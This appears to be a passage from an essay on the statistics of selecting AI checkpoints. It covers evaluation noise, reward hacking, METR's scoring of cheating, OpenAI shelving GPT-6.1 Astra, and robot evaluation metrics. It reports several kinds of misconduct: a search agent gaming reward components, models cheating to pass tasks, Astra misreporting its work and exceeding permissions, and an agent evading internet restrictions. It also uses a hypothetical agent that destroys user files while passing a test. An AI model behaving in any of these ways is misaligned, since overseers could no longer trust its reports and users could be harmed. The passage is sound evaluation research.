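Training reward can also hold steady while a model gets worse at its task. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent whose training reward stayed at 0.50 while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The reward included several components besides correctness, and the agent had learned to collect those instead.

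### Gains smaller than the noise

Verma also found that a small test can lead to choosing the wrong checkpoint. One checkpoint of the search agent scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two sets of about 36 questions, but 55.6% and 35.0% on sets of 500. With 36 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points, wider than most gaps between neighbouring checkpoints. With 500 it is 4.4 points, and Verma adopted 500-question sets for choosing checkpoints.

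Even tests of that size can give different scores for the same checkpoint. The agent's best checkpoint ranked first in two 500-question evaluations, but its average score was 30.8% in one and 23.1% in the other. The choice of questions cannot explain a gap that large, and Verma had not found the cause.

Comparisons of training methods must also account for variation between seeds. With the 5-point spread in Verma's runs, establishing a 2-point gain takes 99 seeds per method. Several of the differences that Li and colleagues report are about this size. When they removed parts of DepGPO one at a time, two of the removals lowered the Terminal-Bench 2.0 score by 1.8 and 2.2 points. The published spread of about one point comes from testing each checkpoint three times, and the paper notes that measuring the variation between trained policies would require separate training runs. If those runs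 vary as much as Verma's, two runs of the same method would differ by 5 or 6 points on average, so neither drop would be reliable.

DepGPO's overall advantage is better supported. It outscored the five other reinforcement learning methods in all four combinations of model and training data, beating the next best by 3.2 to 10.0 points. If all six methods were equally good, a method named in advance would come first in all four only about once in 1,300 tries.

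Verma applied the same standard to the book's earlier claims and withdrew one, that training with 4-bit numbers loses no quality, because it rested on a single seed. The book records one practitioner's runs on one or a few graphics processors, so the figure of 5 points may not hold elsewhere. Other teams can measure their own variation between seeds and use it in the same formula.

### What a pass leaves out

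Larger test sets and more seeds give a better estimate of the success rate, but the success rate does not measure how the model succeeded.

Suppose a model is asked to repair a script and overwrites a file of the user's notes in the process. The checking program inspects only the script, finds that it works, and returns a reward of 1. Now suppose one checkpoint passes 62 of 100 tasks but destroys a file in two of them, while another passes 60 and does no damage. An engineer who ranks checkpoints by success rate will keep the first. Testing both on 10,000 tasks would only confirm that choice, because the success rate doesn't count destroyed files.

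CVaR can't separate them either. With pass-or-fail rewards, no outcome scores lower than a failure, so every checkpoint that fails more than 5% of its tasks has a CVaR of 0 over the worst 5%. The engineer needs a separate count of harmful acts, like the cost in Safety Gym.

The training signal has the same gap. Under GRPO, an update reinforces every command in a successful attempt, including the one that overwrote the notes. DepGPO traces backwards from the files and processes that the checking program inspects, and typically gives a weight of zero to commands with no link to them. By my reading of the formulas, DepGPO would stop rewarding the destructive command but would not discourage it. Li and colleagues designed the rule to help the model learn the task, not to reduce side effects.

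Models sometimes pass a task by cheating. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It reports a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. A third way of scoring the cheating gave about 71 hours. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it has said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

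METR was measuring one model's capability rather than choosing between checkpoints, but anyone who ranks checkpoints by success rate must also decide how to score cheating. Suppose one checkpoint solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, and another solves 45 honestly and passes 15 more by cheating. The second ranks higher, with 60 successes to 50, only if cheating counts as success. Cheating was probably common in METR's test, since it changed the result so much. The test therefore provides little evidence about rare misconduct.

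### A release decided on conduct

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and telling users about its work.

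NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task became hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. Persistence would tend to raise a success rate, so a rule that ranked models by average performance might well have favoured the one OpenAI held back.

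That last step is an inference. The only public information is the decision itself and Jain's explanation, which she gave to the *Wall Street Journal* and other outlets repeated. These reports don't include GPT-6.1 Astra's success rates, how often it misbehaved, or how OpenAI chose this checkpoint from the others in the training run, which may have involved average reward, safety tests or both. The decision is good evidence that a developer applied a standard of conduct before release, but it is not evidence that selecting by average performance caused the problem.

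This episode also differs from an engineer's choice between candidates because OpenAI had only one model to assess. It could decline to release that model, much as a safety budget can reject every policy in a pool. The misconduct was frequent enough to appear in internal tests, so the episode does not show whether those tests would have caught something that happens once in 10,000 tasks.

As of 7 October 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have released the model or set a new release date. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company would keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. Mint notes that a different model was involved in a separate incident on 20 September, when an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training.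 OpenAI responded by pausing training and tool use for its most capable models.

### The same robot checkpoint, six days later

The robot studies here used imitation learning, in which a person operates the robot and the policy learns to copy the recorded actions, with no reward. The results are therefore evidence about testing and choosing policies, but not about how reinforcement learning affects them.

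In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, an inexpensive robot arm had to put a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds. Each test consisted of ten episodes with fixed ball positions. One checkpoint succeeded in 7 of 10 episodes, then in 2 of 10 when the researcher retested it six days later. Chance could explain the drop. Two tests of a policy with an unchanged success rate would differ by five or more successes at most about 4% of the time, but the study includes twelve such pairs of tests, so one gap this large would not be very surprising. The lighting also varied between test days, which may have contributed.

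The twelve pairs used the same ten starting positions both times, and the outcome changed in 40 of the 120 cases. If every episode were an independent draw, 44 changes would be expected. A success from one starting position was therefore weak evidence that the arm would succeed from there again. By the study's own, more cautious test, two checkpoints have to differ by about six successes out of ten before chance is an unlikely explanation.

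The study tested only the final checkpoint of each run, so it was not a selection experiment. But the researcher chose one training recipe because a pilot model scored 9 out of 10. A second model trained with the same recipe and data scored 6 and then 8. The winner's curse predicts a drop, but one this small could easily be chance.

The success rate also did not distinguish between very different failures. In 282 of the 1,340 episodes, the arm never started moving. In another 127 it had a collision, usually knocking the ball out of play, but 19 times hitting the table and four times the camera. All of these episodes score zero, although hitting the camera might cause damage and staying still does not.

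### One large mistake in a long average

Robot tests take a lot of time, so engineers often rank checkpoints without running them on a robot. They show each checkpoint the situations in a recorded demonstration, compare its predicted actions with the human operator's, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest average error.

*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) argues that a policy's average deviation from a demonstration can hide a serious mistake. In its example, one policy follows the demonstration closely except for one large deviation that breaks a cup, while another deviates slightly throughout and reaches its destination. Suppose the demonstration has 100 steps. If the first policy has an error of 0.01 on 99 steps and 1.0 on the other, its average error is about 0.02. If the second has an error of 0.03 on every step, its average is 0.03. An engineer who chooses the policy with the lower average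 error would keep the first one, even though it breaks the cup.

They tested this by adding noise to a trained policy for a simulated box-packing task. One version had a little noise at every step, while the other had more noise but only at critical moments, such as lining up the lid with the box. They chose the amounts so that the average error would be about the same, and ran both versions from the same 50 starting positions.

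| Noise added | Change in success rate | Change in average-error score | Change in RACE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little, at every step | −4 points | −2.46% | −1.42% |
| More, at critical moments | −40 points | −2.47% | −52.69% |

RACE, their alternative, first works out how much successful demonstrations differ from one another in similar situations. A predicted action within that range gets a score of 1. Beyond it, the score in the simplest case is

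$$p_t = \exp\!\left(-\left[\frac{\delta_t}{\eta_t} - 1\right]\right),$$

where δ is the size of the deviation at step t and η is the tolerated size. RACE multiplies the scores together as the episode goes on, so one very low score makes every later product low as well, and then averages these running products over all the steps. If the tolerated deviation is 0.05, the careful policy scores 1. The cup-breaking policy scores about 0.49 if its mistake comes at step 50.

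RACE also did better in larger experiments. On eight simulated tasks, with 12 checkpoints per training run, the correlation between its ranking and the ranking by actual success rate was 0.83, compared with 0.52 for the error measure used in training and −0.22 for the mean squared error of the actions. The mean squared error never ranked the best checkpoint first. In about 1,800 episodes on real robots, RACE again tracked success better than the other measures. These results used settings tuned to each task. With one shared group of settings, the correlation across the simulated tasks fell from 0.80 to 0.69. Kim and colleagues say a chosen checkpoint still needs testing on the robot.

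The formula can also underrate late catastrophes, because it penalises early mistakes more than late ones. A policy that breaks the cup at step 95 scores 0.94. A policy that deviates by 1.5 times the tolerated amount at step 10 and then does everything right scores only 0.64, so an engineer using RACE would choose the policy that breaks the cup. The experiments could not show how often this happens, because they used success rate to judge every ranking, and a robot that broke a cup but completed its task would have counted as a success.
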